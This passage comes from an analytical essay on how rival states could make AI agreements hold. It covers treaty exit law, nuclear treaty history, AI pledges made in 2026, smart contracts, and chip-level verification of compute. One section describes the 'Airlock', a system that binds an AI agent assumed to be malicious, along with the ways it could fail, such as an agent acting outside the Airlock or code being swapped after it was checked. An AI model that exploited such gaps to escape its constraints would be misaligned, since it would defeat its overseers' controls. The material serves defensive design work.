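In intermediate cases, a defection gives the cheater a permanent victory, worth *T* in every later round, with probability *q*, and otherwise leads to *P* as before. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least (*T* − *R*)/[(1 − *q*)(*T* − *P*)], which is 0.5/(1 − *q*) with the payoffs above. If *q* is 0.25, the minimum is about 0.67. If *q* is 0.5 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. A treaty between A and B could therefore hold for years while neither could win by cheating, then fail as soon as one of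 them could.

Fearon thought the advantage of striking first usually narrows the range of workable deals but has rarely eliminated it. The European powers of 1914, for example, had already lived at peace for years with the weapons they had then. AI might be different if a modest lead quickly turned into dominance, but there is little evidence on how quickly that would happen.

### The law of leaving

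A state that wants to get out of a treaty can often do so lawfully. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the conditions. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

| Article | What lets a state out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | The treaty's own exit terms, or the consent of all parties | The state has to follow those terms |
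| 56 | If the treaty says nothing about leaving, evidence that the parties meant to allow it, or a right implied by the treaty's nature | Twelve months' notice |
| 60 | A material breach by the other side | The breach must reject the treaty outright or violate a provision essential to its purpose |
| 62 | A fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee | The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of consent, and the change must radically transform the remaining obligations |

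Courts have read Article 62 more narrowly than its wording suggests. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the project and argued that the end of communism, the project's poor economics and new environmental knowledge had changed the circumstances. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997. A would have an even weaker case if it discovered it could win the race, because A and B expected a shift in power when they signed.

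A would hardly need Article 62, though, because most arms control treaties contain an exit clause that lets a state decide for itself whether to leave. The 1972 treaty on missile defence let either side withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that such clauses ask for reasons but let the departing state judge them. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) lists the remaining constraints, which include acting in good faith, giving reasonable notice and answering for violations committed before leaving.

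Leaving out a withdrawal clause has not always kept states in a treaty. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization in the years after the Second World War, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. All returned within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat their absence as a pause in membership. Helfer thinks negotiators face a dilemma. An easy exit encourages more states to join and to promise more, but it also makes each less willing to invest in an arrangement that others may abandon. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or sign and then break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome.

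### How often states leave

States have withdrawn from treaties more often than many international lawyers used to assume. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. But only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had any withdrawals.

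Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found a much lower rate, with 572 withdrawals and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Schmidt counted only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound, whereas Helfer's total includes routine housekeeping, such as leaving an old labour convention to join its replacement. Both counts cover only multilateral treaties, so they are weak evidence about deals between two rivals.

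Schmidt also found that in the seven years after a state withdrew from a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. States outside the treaty did not react in the same way. This loss may be enough to deter a government that wants to avoid a minor obligation, but it is small for one that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Three nuclear treaties

Treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest precedent for the deal between A and B. The three best-known recent examples have all ended.

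The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. He did not accuse Russia of a breach. The treaty ended in June 2002, as its text allowed.

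The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years before withdrawing in August 2019. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but it dropped that pledge in August 2025.

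The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that is sceptical of arms control, argues that delays like this are typical. In its view, Washington values the negotiating process so highly that it hesitates to challenge violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years of waiting fit this account, although the United States eventually left. It is also possible that officials stayed because they thought a treaty that Russia mostly obeyed was better than none.

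Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 73% of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty, while 74% of Democrats opposed it. A rival that signs with one administration therefore has to consider what the next one will do. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, who argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example when its leader changes, can also make arms control possible.

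New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. In 2021 the Biden administration and Russia agreed to extend the treaty for five years without conditions, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and refusing inspections. It could also have withdrawn on three months' notice, but that would have ended the limits on warheads too.

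New START permitted only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the warhead limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections.

### Transparency and security

Most arms races never produce a treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is inspection. Suppose A wants to verify that B is not building banned weapons. A needs enough access to be likely to catch B cheating, but the same access may show A where B's forces are weak or how to attack them. If A needs more access than B can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach a deal.

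Without this trade-off, according to their model, a deal would always be possible, however much B was tempted to cheat. If inspectors could detect cheating immediately and learned nothing else, A would respond exactly as it would without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. This suggests that the pessimistic result for decisive defections depends on the cheater getting a hidden head start. But the model assumes that the threat comes from arming that B could choose to give up. Inspection would help less if A or B pulled ahead through a better algorithm while obeying every limit in the treaty.

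Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to monitor German rearmament, while Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

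Most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, for example by satellite. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors because by then both sides thought the risk to their secrets was small.

These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since rivals also had other reasons to build weapons.

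Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so A could probably count many of B's from outside. But the same chips can train a weapons system or a translation program. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty states face in limiting costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Inspectors who could tell the two uses apart might also be able to copy B's software. A cap on total computing power should therefore be easier to negotiate than a ban on a particular kind of AI model, and easier still if engineers could build tools that confirm the total without revealing what the chips are doing.

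### Promises about AI in 2026

Companies and governments made several prominent promises about AI in 2026. None was a treaty, and very little would have stopped any party from abandoning its promises.

The AI developer Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that pauses while its rivals continue receives *S*. Because Anthropic had written the policy itself, it could change the terms without a rival's consent. Critics could complain and staff could resign, but nobody could force the company to honour the earlier version.

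In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A matched promise is somewhat stronger, because each company knows that if it sends its evaluators away, the other may follow. This works only as long as both companies want the evaluators to stay.

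On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

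A company that left would risk bad publicity and the displeasure of a government that buys its products and could regulate it. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. It might bring a similar case against a company that secretly ignored the accord, but a company that openly announced its departure would be much harder to accuse of deception.

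The dialogue between the United States and China requires even less of its members. According to Berkowitz, the two governments agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither accepted a limit on what it could build, so either can end the arrangement by not turning up. China set a precedent in July 2024 when it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The best reason for both countries to keep the channel open is that either could use it to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

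The understanding Bessent announced in November, that a human must be involved in any major military operation, comes closer to a real restriction. But even with a published text, compliance would be very hard to check. To prove that a person had made a decision, an army would have to show its rival how its command systems work, information that would be especially useful to an enemy.

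## Can an agreement written in code enforce itself?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody else had the power to enforce it. A promise is harder to break when a program already holds something the promiser would lose by breaking it. This is the idea behind a *smart contract*, a program that holds assets and pays them out when a condition is met.

Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, proposed smart contracts in the 1990s. He described the vending machine as a primitive ancestor, because it holds goods and sells them for coins without a shopkeeper. He also imagined a car loan in which a program would disable the owner's digital keys after a missed payment. He saw that the program would need exceptions, such as not shutting off a car on a motorway.

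### A deposit that neither side controls

Szabo's programs needed somewhere to run that neither party controlled. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, is the best-known example. It is a *blockchain*, a ledger that thousands of computers keep identical copies of and update by the same rules. The ledger records payments in Ethereum's own currency, ether, and also stores programs that can own ether.

Suppose that A and B decide to back their cap on computing power with money:

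1. They publish a program on the ledger that can hold a deposit from each of them.
2. Each transfers its deposit to the program.
3. They name an account that may report breaches. If it reports that A has exceeded the cap, the program sends A's deposit to B, and vice versa.
4. If the account reports no breach within ten years, the program returns both deposits.

Every computer on the network runs the program on the same input and reaches the same result. A's legislature can repudiate the deal and its courts can reinterpret the cap, but neither can take the deposit back.

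However, the computers that run the program can check only what is on the ledger, such as a balance or a date, and not whether A has built a data centre inside a mountain. Programmers call a source of outside facts an *oracle*. A and B could appoint several oracles and follow the majority, but they would still have to trust them. If A bribes enough oracles, it can exceed the cap and keep its deposit.

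The program also controls only what it holds. It can give A's deposit to B, but it cannot close A's data centre. In Forethought's model, neither power could deposit more than the 10 units it controls today, and losing them would not deter a power that could keep the 5,000 units it had promised to its rival.

### The DAO

Even when a program holds all the relevant assets, its rules can have unintended results. The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and used them to vote on which projects to fund. The sale opened on 30 April 2016 and raised about 11.5 million ether in 28 days, then worth more than $150 million and about 14% of all the ether in existence. According to the fund's website, the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

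An investor who disagreed with the others could "split" from the fund and move their share into a new, smaller one. The program sent the investor's ether before reducing their balance. On Ethereum, a payment can trigger code in the account that receives it. An attacker entitled to 100 ether could therefore collect it repeatedly, using an account that responded to each payment by requesting another before the program reduced the balance.

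Programmers began discussing this kind of flaw publicly on 9 June and by 14 June had proposed fixes, which needed the investors' approval. On 17 June an attacker moved 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, into a new fund. Estimates of the ether's value range from about $50 million to more than $60 million, because its price was falling quickly. The rules on splitting locked the money in the new fund for at least 28 days, which gave everyone else time to respond.

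The next day, someone who claimed to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer claimed to have "carefully examined the code" (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*) and presented the withdrawals as a legitimate use of a feature in the program. Nobody proved that the letter was genuine, but its argument was awkward for anyone who had said that the code was the contract. Some Ethereum users considered the attack unethical but valid.

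Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016), with partial success. Ethereum's developers considered a milder change, a *soft fork*, under which miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, would refuse to process withdrawals from the fund. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked users in late June for their views on the proposal. The developers dropped it days later, after researchers showed that attackers could use it to flood miners with useless work.

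That left a *hard fork*, a change to the rules that makes the old and new software disagree about what the ledger contains. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), published on 15 July, described a plan to move all the ether in the DAO and its offshoots into a new contract, from which investors could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, nor any other single body could make the decision. Instead, an online vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would set the default in Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum.

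Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87% of the vote favoured the fork. But voters held only about 5% of all ether, so most owners expressed no view. The fork took place on 20 July. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners adopted it. Investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether when he wrote.

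### Who could revise the ledger

A minority refused to install the change and continued the original chain, on which the attacker's withdrawals still stood. Supporters called this chain Ethereum Classic, and its founding declaration says that the blockchain represents "absolute truth". In a second post, *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) explained that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains, and that the Foundation would concentrate its resources on the new one. Ethereum Classic still operates, with far fewer users.

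The DAO's investors could not amend their program in time, so the people who ran the ledger replaced the ledger. This was the fifth way out, replacement of the whole order. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing what Buterin calls Ethereum's "social layer", the participants who uphold the network and decide its priorities. Some participants had much more influence than others. Developers wrote the fork and chose its default setting, and the Foundation chose which chain to support. Miners and users could still refuse, but that meant staying on a network that most people had left.

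Both groups could keep the ledger they preferred because anyone can copy a ledger. A settlement over physical things cannot split this way. If A and B disagreed about a rewritten treaty, they could not both own the same data centre, even if each kept its own version of the text.

Ethereum's users have sometimes declined to rewrite the ledger after a program failed. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a shared program that several hundred digital wallets relied on, freezing about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Developers proposed restoring the program, but 55% opposed this in an April 2018 vote weighted by ether holdings. The frozen wallets held about 0.5% of all ether, compared with the DAO's 14%, so fewer people had a reason to support a rescue. The DAO's stolen ether was also still locked in one place, which made it easier to return without disturbing other transactions.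 A smart contract was thus harder to revise than an ordinary agreement, but a large enough group with a strong enough motive could still revise it.

### Upgrade keys and time delays

A contract that nobody can alter cannot be repaired, so many later projects divide the contract between two programs. One holds the assets at a permanent address and stores the location of the other, which contains the rules. Whoever has the *upgrade key* can replace that location with another, which puts the users' money under different rules without moving it.

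The upgrade key is like a constitution's revision rule. If one person holds it, that person, or anyone who steals it, can rewrite everything. Some projects require several people to sign each change, and others let holders of the project's tokens vote on it. But in 2022 one user of Build Finance, a venture fund run by token vote, acquired enough tokens to pass a proposal giving that user control of the fund. The user then issued more than a billion new tokens and sold off the fund's holdings. As with South Africa's enlarged Senate, the voting rule stayed the same while the membership changed.

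Many projects also add a *time delay*, often two days, before an approved change takes effect. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money first, but the delay also slows repairs. In September 2021 an update to Compound, an automated lending service, mistakenly made about $90 million worth of tokens available to users. The developers had no way to switch off the payments, and any correction had to go through a seven-day procedure.

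A time delay protects only those who can leave before it ends. Someone with money in a lending service can withdraw it in minutes. If A and B agreed to delay changes to their cap, the delay would have to be long enough for each to rebuild the computing power it had given up, which could take years.

### Code that nobody can change

Some developers have destroyed the key that let them change their contracts. Tornado Cash is a set of Ethereum contracts that pools deposits from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to the original deposit. In 2020, its developers and more than 1,000 volunteers completed a procedure that permanently prevented anyone from changing the main contracts.

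In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million that a North Korean group had stolen. Six users sued. A federal court in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

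The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The appeals court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own code if nobody can change it or stop others from using it. It also noted that North Korean hackers could still use the contracts despite the sanctions. The judges left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

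The ruling interprets one statute, covers only unchangeable contracts, and does not prevent Congress from passing a different law. The government could also still act against people. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it could not agree on two other charges. While the sanctions were in force, many operators who assembled Ethereum's new entries left out transactions involving Tornado Cash, but others included them, so the contracts kept working. If two states built a settlement on a ledger like this, either could threaten the operators in its territory, but would need to reach nearly all operators worldwide to stop the program.

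### Programs that read each other

Smart contracts rely on deposits. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that two players could cooperate without deposits or future rounds in which to punish cheating, if each could read the other's program.

Take a prisoner's dilemma that A and B play once, with the same payoffs as before (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1) and *S* = 0. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then moves. A submits a program with one instruction: if the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect. B's payoff depends on what it submits:

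| B's program | A's program | B's program's move | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to A's | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | 1 |

If either player submits this text, the other does best by submitting it too, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has only one round. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs like these can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

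A's program is fragile because it would defect if B's engineers wrote a program with the same behaviour but one extra space. Researchers have since designed more flexible programs, including some that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to submit "always defect" can do no better than submit it too. Inspecting an AI system is also much harder than comparing two short texts, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers from which its behaviour is hard to predict.

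The equilibrium also depends on each player running the program that the other has read. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list modification after inspection among the main difficulties with this approach. Suppose B shows A the cooperative program and then tries to replace it with one that always defects. Let *r* be the probability that the switch succeeds. If it does, B gets 5, and if it fails, A's program detects the different text and B gets 1. The attempt is worth 1 + 4*r* on average, so B will try it whenever *r* is above 0.5. In general, cooperation holds only if

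*r* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

If the temptation payoff were 101 instead of 5, a 2% chance of a successful switch would be enough to break the deal. An agreement covering a technology that promised a decisive strategic advantage would therefore need almost perfect protection against tampering.

An attacker used this kind of switch on Tornado Cash in May 2023. Token holders could still change parts of the service by vote, and they approved a proposal from the attacker that appeared to repeat an earlier, harmless one. The attacker then deleted the approved program and placed a different one at the same address, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes against about 700,000 legitimate ones. The deposits stayed in the main contracts, which nobody could alter.

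Schlegel and Sun discuss one remedy, a *trusted execution environment*, which is a protected part of a chip that can prove to an outsider which code it is running. They note that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments, for example by studying how a program uses the chip's memory. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras instead proposes a wrapper that binds AI agents to the moves they declare, so that they do not have to read each other's source code. Both remedies bring back an enforcer, because the players have to trust whoever made the chip or runs the wrapper.

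### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is the most developed recent proposal. It proposes a way to bind an AI agent that acts outside a blockchain, for example by making payments or sending documents, even if the agent is malicious. The agent works inside the Airlock, a program that controls everything the contract protects. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the action if the proof fails.

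The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed expert has rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. It pays the fee once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass without this proof, the family gets the €300 back.

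Each tool, such as the one for booking hotels, comes with a model of everything that could happen when the agent uses it. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that using the tool with input *i* in state *s* could lead to state *s′*, and let *C*(*s′*) mean that *s′* satisfies the contract. The central requirement is then

for every *s′*, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) then *C*(*s′*)

Suppose the agent has already committed €900. A request to book a hotel for at most €1,000, including fees, passes because the total cannot exceed €1,900. A request for up to €1,200 fails because the total could reach €2,100. The agent cannot always see the full state, so its proof must cover every state consistent with what it can see. The model must also allow at least one outcome, because otherwise an action the model did not cover would pass automatically.

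Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the contract holds from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The contract starts in a state that satisfies its terms, and every permitted step from such a state stays within them. The Airlock also takes its own steps between the agent's actions, for example to end the contract before a deadline. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean 4, software that verifies each line of a mathematical argument.

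The result rests on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | The models include everything the tools can do | A booking leads to a charge that the model left out |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its terms, and the Airlock's own steps preserve them | The Airlock waits too long and misses the deadline |
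| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes a payment after the Airlock has checked it |
| Fidelity | The records match the world | The records show a room that the hotel has cancelled |
| Adequacy | Meeting the formal terms gives the parties the protection they wanted | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has another way to send email |

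Smart contracts have similar problems with fidelity and isolation. The Airlock cannot observe a hotel room, so the parties have to rely on the hotel's records. They appoint an expert in advance, such as an AI model with fixed instructions, to settle questions that no formula can, and accept its verdict as the truth. The Airlock can protect the passport because it holds the passport. If the travel agency had kept a copy, no proof requirement could stop the agency from sending it elsewhere. Gaps in the terms are a problem for any contract.

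The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will get anything done. If the agent cannot find a proof in time, the Airlock does nothing, and the family may get its €300 back but have no holiday booked. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate their system with a worked example, using simplified proofs, in which an agent tries to book a hotel that pays it commission. They leave testing with working agents to later research. They recommend measuring whether the contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs quickly enough, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. They also recommend counting rejected requests, so that a system that refused everything would not look successful.

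A and B would find isolation the hardest assumption to satisfy. The travel agency's agent can reach the family's passport only through the Airlock, but A's government owns its data centres and employs their engineers. The government could let its AI agents obey the cap inside the Airlock while people trained another model on chips that were never connected to the Airlock.

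## Can chips and inspections prove that a promise about AI is being kept?

The Airlock cannot control chips that never connect to it. To hold A to its cap, B needs to know where A's AI chips are, how much work they do, and what kind.

### Why computing power?

Developers build AI models from algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without leaving a trace, but computing power requires physical hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the advantages of computing power for a regulator. Outsiders can often spot the data centres that large training runs need. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips because very few companies make them. Engineers can also measure it by counting arithmetic operations.

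Arms inspectors have long depended on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can check such measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting the operations used to train a model is an imperfect substitute, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations each year. A cap on A's computing power would therefore allow more capable models over time unless A and B kept lowering it.

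### What a verifier can check

A chip's location is the easiest thing to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

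It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated. Ansari found no systematic tests in which the operator tried to disguise the work.

The amount of work A's chips have done is the hardest to establish, because B wants proof that A has not trained a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, discusses a method called *compute accounting*, in which A declares everything its chips did and the verifier checks that the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done.

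Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and A owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days the data centre could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A run just over the limit would use only about 0.4% of that capacity, so an account of 99% of the centre's computing could still miss it.

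### A guarantee built into the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose flexHEG, hardware that would keep these accounts itself. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller chip, the *guarantee processor*. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it and sign statements about it.

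If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate alarm system would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. The owner's rivals would then stop receiving valid statements from that device. Manufacturers could also make the alarm destroy the AI chip.

The guarantee processor would attach a signed *receipt* to each result, recording how many operations went into it. Suppose three devices contribute 3 × 10²³, 4 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ operations to a model. Their processors could combine the receipts into a single statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. B would learn that A had obeyed the limit, but not that the total was 9 × 10²³.

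The same hardware could support either kind of commitment. It could simply report to B, or its processor could also store a set of rules and block any operation that broke them. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner or to a group of states that had to approve every change. To keep the software current, the processor could disable the chip if it went, for example, three months without an update.

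David Dalrymple, who proposed the idea, originally wanted the rules to limit what any later rules could contain, much as double entrenchment protects a constitution's amendment procedure. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to apply them and get a permanent layer of software right the first time. They also doubt that governments with the power to write the rules would agree to restrict themselves.

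A guarantee processor could not detect what people did with the results. If A's chips searched a computer system for security flaws, the processor could not show whether A meant to repair or exploit them. B would also need to trust the factory, since a hidden change there would affect every device. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be public and both sides to monitor production.

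### Commitments that the owner cannot revoke

Petrie and colleagues describe a middle option between reporting and externally imposed rules, the *binding commitment*. The owner of a flexHEG device locks it into a set of rules for a fixed term, during which even the owner cannot remove them. The device can prove to others that the lock is in place. A and B could each commit on condition that the other did the same, without creating any authority above them.

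A fixed term makes the deal easier to revise later, but its expiry is dangerous. If both sides' locks ran out on the same day, each side would have to guess what the other would do next. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing well before the commitment expires, so that a refusal to renew serves as a warning.

For example, suppose that A and B have a million devices each and agree to renew every January, a year before the current lock ends:

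| Date | What happens | A's devices stay locked until | B's devices stay locked until |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Both lock all their devices for two years | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| January 2029 | Both add a year | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| January 2030 | A renews 100,000 devices, B renews none, and A stops | End of 2030, except for 100,000 locked until the end of 2031 | End of 2030 |
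| January 2031 | B can use its devices freely | 900,000 are free | All are free |

In January 2030, A learns that B may be leaving the agreement, but B's devices keep obeying the cap for almost another year. The ABM Treaty also gave Russia six months' warning, but nothing in the missiles themselves would have stopped the United States from breaking the limits during that time.

The two sides renew in batches because one of them has to go first. If A had renewed all its devices at once, it would have spent 2031 under the cap while B was free. Because they take turns renewing 100,000 devices at a time, neither side risks more than a tenth of its stock. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking turns like this because it would be hard to make the devices enforce the promise to renew.

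The lock's strength depends on who can change the software. If B could update its devices alone, it could remove the rules. If nobody could update them, engineers could not fix flaws they discovered later. Smart contract developers face the same choice when they decide whether to keep an upgrade key.

B could also use the year of warning to prepare. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any such agreement by producing ordinary ones. A binding commitment therefore prevents B from changing the rule alone or ignoring it on the locked devices, but only slows B's exit.

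By one estimate from a simple model, rivals would prefer to stay in an agreement based on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) only under three conditions. Detection would have to be fast enough to keep a defector's chance of winning at 75% or less. Both sides would have to believe that an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and neither could value victory more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

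As a rough calculation, let the agreement be worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as the agreement. If A valued victory at 3, it would stay in the agreement only if its chance of winning was below about 37%.

### MIRI's draft agreement and the chips nobody declares

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley released one of the fullest drafts of a treaty on AI, written by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett. Its two main parts are controls on chips and restrictions on research.

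*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. One would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times lower than the limits in two of the others. It would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. It would require monitoring of training from 10²² operations and of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

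The draft is the only one of the eight that would gather the chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features inside the chips. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check whether it gave the declared result. If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the operators would switch the chips off and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Any chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

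Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could control declared chips and track new ones. As a crude but reliable fallback, a government can cut the power to a known data centre and stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and does not examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the central difficulty for A and B.

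Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips it counted. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. If a government hid a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected.

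A site at the edge of detectability could break the draft's limit within days, because 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The search would matter most when the treaty began, because inspectors would track every new chip from then on.

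Research is even harder to monitor through chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.
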